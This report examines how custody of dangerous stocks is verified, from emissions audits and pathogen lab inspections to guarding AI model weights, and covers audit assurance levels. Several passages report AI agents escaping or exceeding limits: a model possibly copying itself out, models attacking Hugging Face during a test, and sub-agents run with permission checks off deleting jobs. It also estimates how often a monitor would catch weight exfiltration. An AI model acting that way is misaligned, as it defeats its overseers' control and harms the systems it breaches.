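The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its introduction. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still win business through a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. They also caution that two years is a short time, and that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

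### How far the result carries over to custody

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and factory emissions differ from dangerous stocks in many ways. But their finding about who hires the auditor probably does apply to dangerous stocks, because an auditor of plutonium stores also wants repeat business.

Repeat readings would be less effective for plutonium stores. More than 40% of the true readings in Gujarat were above the limit, so a college that repeated a reading had a good chance of exposing an invented clean result. Missing plutonium is much rarer. Suppose that one store in 1,000 has a shortfall, and that an auditor reports 100 stores to be in order without visiting any. A second team that measured 20 of those stores would have only about a 2% chance of finding a shortfall.

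One remedy is to create a discrepancy deliberately. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer changes something at random and then sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could arrange with a plant's director to move one canister out of a store before the auditor arrived. An auditor who didn't check the store would fail the test, even though nobody had stolen anything. The same test would work on the plant's own staff.

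The colleges also knew where to measure, because a factory's boiler stack and drain are easy to find. A second team can likewise reweigh the canisters on a plant's list, but it would be no better than the first at finding an unlisted store.

About 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. The researchers saw signs that, where plants hired their own auditors, especially dirty plants were more likely to skip the audit. Better auditors don't help if the holder refuses to let them in, as North Korea did.

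### When a regulator inspects its own laboratories

A public inspectorate doesn't have to compete for customers, but it may belong to the same organisation as the places it inspects. The US Select Agent Program, for example, registers and inspects laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The CDC, part of the health department, runs it jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the agriculture department, and both agencies have their own laboratories in the programme.

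GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme fell short on all five of its tests. Many of the experts it consulted doubted that inspectors could be entirely independent when they examined their own agency's laboratories. The agencies had taken some precautions. In 2003 the CDC moved its inspectors to an office without registered laboratories, and in 2012 the two agencies agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories owned by the agriculture department. But APHIS led at least three of those inspections later that year, including one at a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO they had overlooked the change.

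CDC inspectors still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human diseases than their colleagues at APHIS.

The programme also handled some failures at its parent department differently from those elsewhere. Laboratories often inactivate pathogens, destroying their harmful effects while keeping features they want to study, but the process sometimes fails. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), an earlier report with the same main title, found that the number of such failures between 2003 and 2015 was unknown. HSToday quotes GAO's finding that the programme referred failures at various laboratories for further investigation and enforcement, but not two at the health department in 2014. The difference might have been favouritism, or it might have been accidental, because the programme had no consistent written criteria for such cases.

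Officials had a reasonable defence of the arrangement. Inspectors who came across an unfamiliar technique could ask a CDC or APHIS scientist about it. The CDC's inspectors also worked in an office that prepares for emergencies, which helped them respond quickly in 2015 when a military laboratory was found to have been sending out live anthrax by mistake. CDC officials added that their agency's own risk assessment hadn't identified structural independence as a key concern, but this point is weaker than the other two because the assessment came from the agency whose independence was in question.

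Both departments agreed with GAO's recommendations. Since December 2017, a joint procedure has required each agency to lead the inspections of the other's laboratories, and officials check compliance before and after each inspection. An outside review in March 2019 made eight further recommendations about independence, and GAO says the programme had acted on some of them by September 2020. GAO now lists all 11 of its own recommendations as implemented.

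Having two agencies inspect each other removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but both may prefer to be lenient. Great Britain gives the job to a separate health and safety agency. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs* reports that GAO found more structural independence in the foreign regulators it examined. Their laboratories aren't necessarily safer, since an independent agency still needs people who understand the work.

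### Internal audit at an AI developer

Companies that build the most capable AI models have a stronger reason than most to keep verification in-house, because every outsider who examines how they protect the weights learns something useful to a thief. One option is an internal audit office, whose staff work for the company but report to the board instead of the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies commonly have one.

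*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is a design proposal, so it can't show how well such a function would perform. Gomez, Buick and colleagues distinguish audits of the model's behaviour, of the technical systems around it, and of how the company makes decisions. Protection of the weights falls under the audit of technical systems, which would test whether access controls work, whether logs record what they should, whether monitoring produces alarms that people can act on, and whether the response team can contain an incident.

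Such tests go further than reading policies. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents but failed to patch known vulnerabilities before its 2017 data breach. An auditor who had read only the documents could have given the company a good report.

The office could also check cryptographically that the weights in use match the weights that passed safety tests. A match would be evidence that the company's records are correct, but not that the company alone has the weights.

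How much the office can assure depends heavily on management. Professional standards call for unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, but managers may withhold technical information for security reasons. Gomez and colleagues say that the auditors should then offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't examine. The auditors may also need to borrow engineers from the teams they audit, who could end up checking controls they recently designed. A cooling-off period would help, but experts are already scarce and it would leave fewer available. Managers also have to fix the problems the auditors find, so the board must be willing to insist that they do. If a company's founder dominates the board, the office may in effect report to the founder.

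Outside specialists could make up for some of these weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the office:

| Staffing | Main strength | Main weakness | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Know the systems and can follow up repairs | Outsiders may see it as "marking one's own homework" | Low |
| Employees plus outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Harder to coordinate | Medium |
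| An outside firm | Quick to set up and looks more independent | Knows less about the company and may want to sell it other services | High |

They favour a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outsiders. The ratings are their own judgments, and bringing in an outsider doesn't guarantee independent evidence. They give the example of METR, an AI evaluation organisation that reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and didn't directly inspect the sensitive evidence. An outside reviewer working this way can find weak reasoning but has to trust the company about the facts.

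High-risk areas usually get one audit a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Automated checks could run continuously, but someone would have to audit those too. An internal audit office is therefore better suited to testing warning systems than to providing prompt warnings itself.

### What insiders do better, and the replies

The strongest reason to rely on insiders is that they know the site, down to which valve sticks and which cupboard nobody has opened since the last move. Outside inspectors tend to check what is easy to check. APHIS officials told GAO that inspectors can easily confirm that a door has a lock, but find it harder to judge whether staff carry out procedures safely. Some laboratory representatives complained about time-consuming checks to confirm that "Rob" in one record was the same person as the registered "Robert" in another.

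But people who know a place well may stop questioning it. The staff at THORP were so sure the loss was a paperwork error that they kept the plant running. The military laboratory mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Outsiders don't always do better. The Select Agent Program let laboratories verify their own procedures, so it had little chance of catching the mistake. Outsiders are probably most useful for testing the assumptions that everyone on site shares, with insiders explaining how things work.

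Insiders are also on site every day. The Select Agent Program inspects most laboratories at least twice every three years. If each visit lasts a week, inspectors are present on little more than 1% of working days. The rest of the time, only someone on site can notice that a colleague is working alone at night or that a freezer door is open. Outsiders can use seals, cameras and unannounced visits to narrow this gap but not close it. Daily presence doesn't guarantee detection, though. Smirnov's colleagues were at work every day and didn't notice his thefts.

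When something goes wrong, a guard can lock a door or an engineer can cut off an account within minutes. An outside inspector may first have to travel to the site, then write a report that several people must approve. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review of the agency's own inspectors, recommended finding out why some of their reports took more than 30 days. The review also counts in favour of insiders, since the CDC was looking for faults in its own work.

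Insiders who can act quickly don't always do so, as the delay at THORP showed. A manager who fears for his job may spend the first hours working out whom to blame. After the laboratory accidents of 2014 and 2015, GAO found that the plans of the CDC, the Defense Department and the Army for carrying out reforms lacked some deadlines. Insiders should stop a loss without waiting for permission, but requiring them to notify an outside body at the same time would make the loss harder to hide.

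Of the arguments against outside audits of AI developers, the risk of leaks is the hardest to answer. An outside auditor needs to know how the defences work, and that knowledge could help an attacker even if the auditor never sees the weights. If 200 employees already have access to a system, adding four auditors raises the number of possible leakers by only 2%. But those four may also know the defences of several other companies, which would make them attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service.

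Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with a clean room, where auditors examine sensitive files on isolated machines that log all their activity and prevent them from taking anything away. A company can also limit each auditor's access to what the task requires. These precautions are better at protecting the files than at preventing auditors from revealing what they remember. But excluding outsiders doesn't prevent leaks by insiders, and an outsider may be the only person willing to report that too many employees have access.

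None of these advantages helps with a holder that wants to deceive, so outsiders have to check the declaration itself. Much of the daily work is better left to insiders:

| Task | Who should lead | What the other side adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recording transfers and counting stock | Staff on site | Inspectors re-measure a random sample |
| Stopping a loss in progress | Staff on site | An outside body receives notice at once |
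| Testing whether controls work as written | Internal audit office | Outsiders repeat some of the tests |
| Routine measurements for a regulator | Auditors whom the regulator assigns and pays | A second team repeats some readings |
| Finding forgotten stock | Staff, searching every room | Outsiders check that the search covered places without an owner |
| Finding hidden stock | Public or international inspectors | Employees can report what they know |
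| Confirming a declaration to other companies or states | Inspectors the holder doesn't control | Staff provide records and access |

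## Custody of AI model weights, which can be copied

Staff and inspectors can share the work of guarding plutonium because a theft reduces the amount that remains. Copying model weights leaves the original file intact, so a material balance would show no loss however many copies had been taken. Even a pathogen thief has to take a live sample and grow it, whereas a copied file is complete immediately.

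Recovering a stolen copy doesn't end the loss either, because the thief may have made others. Seizing Smirnov's uranium took it out of his possession. If the police had found a disk of model weights on his balcony, they would also have needed to establish that he hadn't copied it, which they could not have done by examining the disk.

### Where the copies are

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter and 2 terabytes at two bytes. Either version fits on a portable drive. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the smaller one takes about 13 minutes to copy and the larger about 27.

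The developer needs many copies for ordinary business. RAND lists five settings in which companies have to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the service it sells over the internet, and the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves. The imaginary developer's copies might look like this:

| Copies | Purpose | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Restarting after a crash, or going back to an earlier stage | 2 TB or more |
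| Serving copies | Answering customers | 1 TB |
| Copies at cloud partners | Selling the model through other companies' data centres | 1 TB |
| Backups | Surviving a fire or a failed disk | 1 to 2 TB |
| Compressed versions | Running more cheaply, with each number rounded to half a byte | 0.5 TB |
| Research variants | Experiments and safety tests | 1 to 2 TB |

Serving copies are probably the most numerous. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, the 1-terabyte version needs at least ten chips. A developer with 20,000 chips could therefore run up to 2,000 copies at once, and would start and stop some of them as demand changed during the day.

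The research variants may be the easiest to overlook. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the models that companies use internally, lists several kinds. Some have no built-in safeguards, so that staff can test what the model can do. Researchers trained others to cheat or deceive in order to study that behaviour. The essay recommends that companies keep a full inventory of these variants, because a small internal one may never go through the tests that would show it needs stronger protection.

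### What a developer can record

The basic record is a register that lists each copy's location, hash and the person responsible for it. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so staff can confirm that a copy matches the register by calculating its hash again. Unlike weighing plutonium, this check has no measurement error, but it can't detect a theft made by copying the weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

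Staff can also scan the company's machines for unregistered copies. They have to search for more than known hashes, because a compressed version has a different hash from the original.

Access logs record who opened the weights and when. Companies usually encrypt stored weights too, and the system that manages the encryption keys can log every request for one. An encrypted copy is useless without its key, so if a backup drive goes missing and the log contains no request for its key, the weights probably haven't been exposed. But the key log can't record what happens to the weights after an authorised program decrypts them to run them.

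Records of outbound traffic come closest to a direct test for theft. Suppose the developer sends its customers a trillion tokens of text a day, which is 4 terabytes at about four bytes per token. A thief who smuggled out the 1-terabyte version over 100 days would add 10 gigabytes a day, or 0.25%. The developer can count outgoing bytes exactly, but it doesn't know in advance how many there should be, and demand can easily change by more than 0.25% from day to day.

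Dividing the total into smaller accounts helps here, as it does in a nuclear plant. If 2,000 copies share the 4 terabytes equally, each group of chips sends out 2 gigabytes a day. If the hardware held each group to that amount, a thief who controlled one group would need 500 days to get the whole model out, even if the group sent nothing to customers, though a thief who controlled all 2,000 groups would need only six hours. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits, which some thought incredibly useful and easy to combine with normal business and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

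Each of these records supports different claims about custody:

| Record | Correctness | Completeness | Sole possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with hashes | Strong evidence, if staff recalculate the hashes | None | None |
| Scan for weight files | Some | Good for the machines scanned | None |
| Access logs | Some, by showing who could have altered a copy | Some, by showing copies made without registration | Some |
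| Key logs | Little | Some, by showing copies that someone decrypted | Some, for copies that stayed encrypted |
| Outbound traffic records | None | None | Some, for theft over the network |

The only evidence that nobody else has the weights is records in which nobody noticed anything suspicious. Those records have to cover every copy since training began, because a gap of 13 minutes could be long enough for someone to copy the model. Nuclear inspectors who lose continuity of knowledge can measure the plutonium again, but measuring the weights cannot show whether someone copied them during a gap in the logs.

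Deleted copies raise the same difficulty. A cloud partner can confirm that it has erased a model at the end of a contract, and the developer can mark that copy as deleted in the register. An auditor could check that the file is no longer on the partner's disks, but could not rule out that the partner kept a copy elsewhere.

An employee who can copy the weights may also be able to delete the log entry that records the copying. The insider might also be an AI model, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model working inside the company could try to copy itself out. One proposed solution is the secure weight module, hardware that would run the model without ever releasing the weights.

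### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights introduced a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It drew on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. Each level takes its definition from the attackers it should stop, and includes all the measures from the levels below. These are the ones most relevant to custody:

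| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, and encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, and monitoring of copies across the company's network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying harder, and approval by several people for sensitive access |
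| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware protection for the logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervision of everyone with access |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) was a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements.

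The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed more at each higher level. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some were sure that a developer couldn't protect the weights without cutting the number drastically, perhaps to a few dozen, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

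A developer's model weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. RAND points out that thieves can still steal a well-protected model if a less secure copy exists somewhere else. A company might keep its main store at SL4 but forget a checkpoint on a research server at SL1, so it can't know its security level without a complete register of copies.

Reaching a security level also doesn't establish who has the weights, because the levels describe how hard a future theft would be. A developer that reaches SL4 next year may already have had a copy stolen this year, and the new defences won't recover it.

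### Where developers stand

No outside body publishes a security level for each developer. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, said that the companies' levels weren't publicly stated anywhere and gave the speaker's own estimate. It also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. That would fall short of SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

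*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies broadly at SL3. This is one author's judgment, based on company disclosures and reported incidents. The essay also describes Anthropic's security lapses in early 2026 as signs of a low baseline. That is hard to reconcile with a level that is supposed to stop insiders, although a company can have many SL3 measures in place and still lack an important one.

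Anthropic has disclosed more than most. In May 2025 it announced measures meant to protect its weights against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. Its February 2026 risk report had sections on weight security and on its own models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the limits on outgoing data ran at the network level, whereas SL4 calls for limits in hardware. It also notes that the risk report listed models by family, apparently grouping internal variants of Claude Opus 4.6 with the public version. Readers therefore couldn't use the list to count variants or copies.

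*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of the company, quotes a version of its policy that covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The critique argues that the promise to resist corporate spies has to include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which is a demanding standard if those companies' machines run the model. Whether Anthropic met its commitment is disputed, but even if it did, the commitment gave no assurance against a well-placed employee recruited by a foreign government.

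### Theft, unauthorised access and imitation

News reports about "stolen AI" can refer to quite different events:

| Event | What the outsider gets | Can the developer stop further use? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of weights | The model itself | No |
| Unauthorised access | Answers from a model on the developer's or a partner's machines | Yes, by cutting off access |
| Distillation | A different model, trained on the original's answers | No, but it can try to block further collection |

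The clearest loss of weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta shared the weights with researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks copies were circulating publicly online. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on a memory stick.

In the Mistral case, which RAND counts as arguable, the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that someone at an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Both leaks apparently came from outsiders who had received the weights legitimately. The companies could learn of the leaks because the recipients, or someone who later obtained the files, made them public. If a thief had kept the files for private use, the companies would not have had that warning.

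In April 2026 Anthropic lost control of access to a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April, according to The Next Web, but withheld it from general release because of its ability to attack computer systems. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the group backed up its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

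A risk report that Anthropic published in August described contractors reaching Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work. This may or may not be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company learned of the problem from an outside tip in April. The access route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, contractors could use it to reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken any weights.

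The 90-minute response was useful because the model was still on machines Anthropic could cut off access to. If the contractors had copied the weights on the first day, an equally quick response weeks later would have achieved almost nothing. Anthropic's conclusion that they didn't is plausible, since permission to ask a model questions is different from permission to read its files. But that conclusion is Anthropic's own, and the company discovered the access only because of a tip.

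Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. The imitator sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It estimates that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

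Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, or got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on every entry, but they don't refute the main accusation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier in the year.

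A developer's inventory does not help against distillation. The new model has its own weights, so its hash matches nothing in the register, and the developer may still have the only copy of the original. Limits on outgoing data may not help much either. A billion tokens is about 4 gigabytes of text, so even ten billion would be only 4% of the size of the 1-terabyte file. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected imitators.

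Someone who distills a model usually gets less than someone who steals its weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He expected companies to get better at detecting and stopping distillation. A thief with the weights wouldn't need further access to the original model.

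### What a lack of reported thefts shows

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of one of its leading closed models. This is good evidence that nobody has published such weights, because outsiders would soon have noticed, as they did with LLaMA. It is much weaker evidence that no foreign intelligence service or criminal group has stolen a copy and kept it private.

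Suppose that developers notice 30% of quiet thefts and that half of those become public, so that each theft has a 15% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing nothing would then be 85% after one theft, 44% after five independent thefts and about 4% after twenty. Under these assumptions, the lack of reports is evidence against frequent theft but only weak evidence against a single theft. Someone who initially thought one theft and no theft equally likely should lower the probability of a theft only from 50% to 46%.

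Both percentages are guesses, and companies have reasons not to disclose breaches. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of the breach from the press more than a year later. Prosecutors sometimes make thefts public whether or not the company wants them to. Axios notes that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case involved an insider, but Axios describes the charge as theft of trade secrets, so it isn't a confirmed theft of model weights.

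The distillation campaigns are slight evidence that the companies running them have not stolen weights. A company that already had the weights of the best American models would have less reason to collect billions of tokens of their answers. But a company that had stolen one model might still want answers from the next, and a government that had stolen weights might not share them with the companies.

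An incident in July 2026 gives some indication of how much developers notice about their own systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous system had attacked it. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had published its warning, and on 21 July it said that they had carried out the attack during an internal security test.

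This single case did not involve theft of OpenAI's weights, and the machines that store weights may be monitored more closely than a test environment. But OpenAI had designed that environment to be isolated and had strong reason to notice activity leaving it. Other developers may have similar blind spots, since Alper reports that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its agents and that Meta and Google have observed similar behaviour. A developer that reports no sign of stolen weights relies on the same kind of monitoring, which a careful thief would try to evade.

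## Outside audits of how AI developers guard their weights

An outside auditor can test whether a developer's monitoring works and whether the developer's statements about its security are true, but can't prove that nobody has copied the weights.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compared the published policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They judged that the policies fully covered information security, which includes theft of weights, but only partly covered misuse and unintended behaviour. Outsiders can check little of what these policies say. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer and mainly tested what the models could do. The "system cards" that companies publish with new models sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

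### One claim, from plan to risk report

Anthropic says nobody can access its model weights without a second person's approval. The claim is easy to follow over time because the company has published several documents about it.

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Alongside the October 2024 version, it described the controls it was planning for model weights. Employees would get only temporary access, and would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. The company also planned to use fake weight files to catch intruders.

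Two-party approval, which was part of the May 2025 announcement, is also one of ten controls in Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, according to a security blogger's commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six. If each control is equally likely to have a redacted caveat, there is a 60% chance that two-party approval has one.

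The controls belong to a standard called ASL-3. The August report still excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope, along with state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date, the same month it announced its new protections, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The wider exclusion may describe more accurately what the controls can do, but an auditor who tests a company only against its own policy is using a standard that the company can lower.

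Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect. It is adding data centres run by providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. It also expects that blocking other ways to misuse or imitate its models will make stealing the weights more attractive.

Outsiders without access can only argue from what a company has published, as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* does. Its author sent Anthropic a version a month or two before publication, and Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, left a note on the post. Such an exchange can't settle whether Anthropic is meeting its commitments, because the evidence is inside the data centres.

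### What outsiders have been allowed to check

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic expected independent experts to validate its threat assessment and periodically attack its systems, and outside auditors to test a sample of its controls. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 has a section on audits. An auditor may therefore have tested two-party approval, but a reader of the August report would still not know whether the caveats matter.

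The best-documented outside reviews concern subjects other than weight security. METR, the evaluation organisation, examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research. Anthropic gave it non-public material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR later published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

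METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. The version METR received had five passages that were presumably missing from the public one. The published report includes an appendix on weight security, but a reviewer can assess the risk of sabotage without testing who can copy the weights.

A test closer to custody took place in February and March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This is good evidence that an outsider with access can find weaknesses that staff missed.

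*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also lists how much of this traffic the monitors examine. The figure is 0.2% for some internal traffic in which agents use software tools. If an agent needed 100 separate calls to smuggle out weights by such a route, and the monitor picked calls at random, the chance that it would examine at least one of them would be about 18%. It would still have to flag that call as suspicious. Other defences might stop the theft, but outsiders can do this calculation only because Anthropic published the figure.

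Anthropic keeps much of the control over when a wider review happens. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 requires a third party to review a risk report only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic judges the report to be "significantly redacted". Beyond that requirement, Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it aims to have credible outsiders review the reports.

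In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewer. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and suggests requesting a review at least next time. Separately, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a plan for METR to review incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

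### Four levels of assurance

The reviews so far have differed in what the reviewer saw, which makes them hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues propose a common scale. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and the paper's dozens of other authors don't all endorse every claim in it.

They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party that has secure access to information the company does not publish. Auditors would verify the company's claims, and would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence the result deserves:

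| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, records of incidents, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
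| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, evidence from the chips, unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

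The cost figures are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits.

They also warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined but still mislead readers about the company's overall security. An auditor might find that the main model is well protected without knowing that the company has sent a customised version to a customer's data centre. Another might test only the public service, with its passwords and usage limits, and miss that the servers storing the weights are poorly defended. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company.

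In their view, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible because neither the necessary tools nor the organisations exist. At AAL-3, an auditor would need to account for a company's use of computing power well enough to notice a large undeclared training run, which is technically difficult. AAL-4 would also need tamper-evident logs and chips that can produce proof of what they have been running. One system that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets has worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

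The organisational demands are as great. An AAL-3 audit requires several accredited firms for several years, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 would probably need governments to take part. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

### What each level could establish about custody

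Brundage and colleagues designed the scale for all the risks a developer creates, and they don't work out what each level would mean for the custody of weights. The imaginary developer with 2,000 serving copies is a useful case for working that out.

At AAL-1 the auditor would learn almost nothing about custody. Asking a model questions gives no evidence of where its files are or who can copy them. The auditor could compare the company's written description of its security with its policy and point out gaps, but would still rely on the company's word.

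At AAL-2 the auditor could have staff recalculate the hashes of some registered copies to test whether the register is correct. She could also examine requests for access. If employees asked for access to weights 10,000 times in a year and ten requests went through without a second approval, she would have to check about 2,590 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, by the formula that inspectors use for canisters. A program could check all 10,000 in seconds, if the company let her run one.

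An outside auditor would have more trouble with access that nobody logged. The August report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied a file instead, there would have been no damage for anyone to notice.

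At AAL-3 the auditor could search any of the developer's systems for unregistered copies, as the staff at Fort Detrick searched every freezer. This is the lowest level that would give substantial evidence that the register is complete. The search might still miss copies on machines owned by cloud companies, because a contract with the developer doesn't by itself let an auditor inspect another company's data centre.

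An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be lying, so she would not depend on logs that its managers could edit. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft or computing power left out of the accounts. If the checks found no discrepancies, she would have strong evidence that nobody had taken a copy of the weights since the checks began.

She could not say the same about the period before the checks began. If continuous checks started in January 2028, they would not reveal a copy that someone took in 2027. But developers replace their models often, and a model trained entirely after the checks began would have no unchecked period. For showing sole possession, starting the checks before the training run may therefore matter as much as the level of the audit.

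### How to get companies to accept an audit

An audit is only one part of a system that makes companies improve. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also drew on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

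They concluded that such a system needs four elements. Someone must have the authority, money and expertise to run it. Companies must know what security measures to take, someone must check that they have taken them, and there must be consequences if they haven't. When one of these elements was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The assurance levels deal mainly with the checking, so most of the system would still have to be built.

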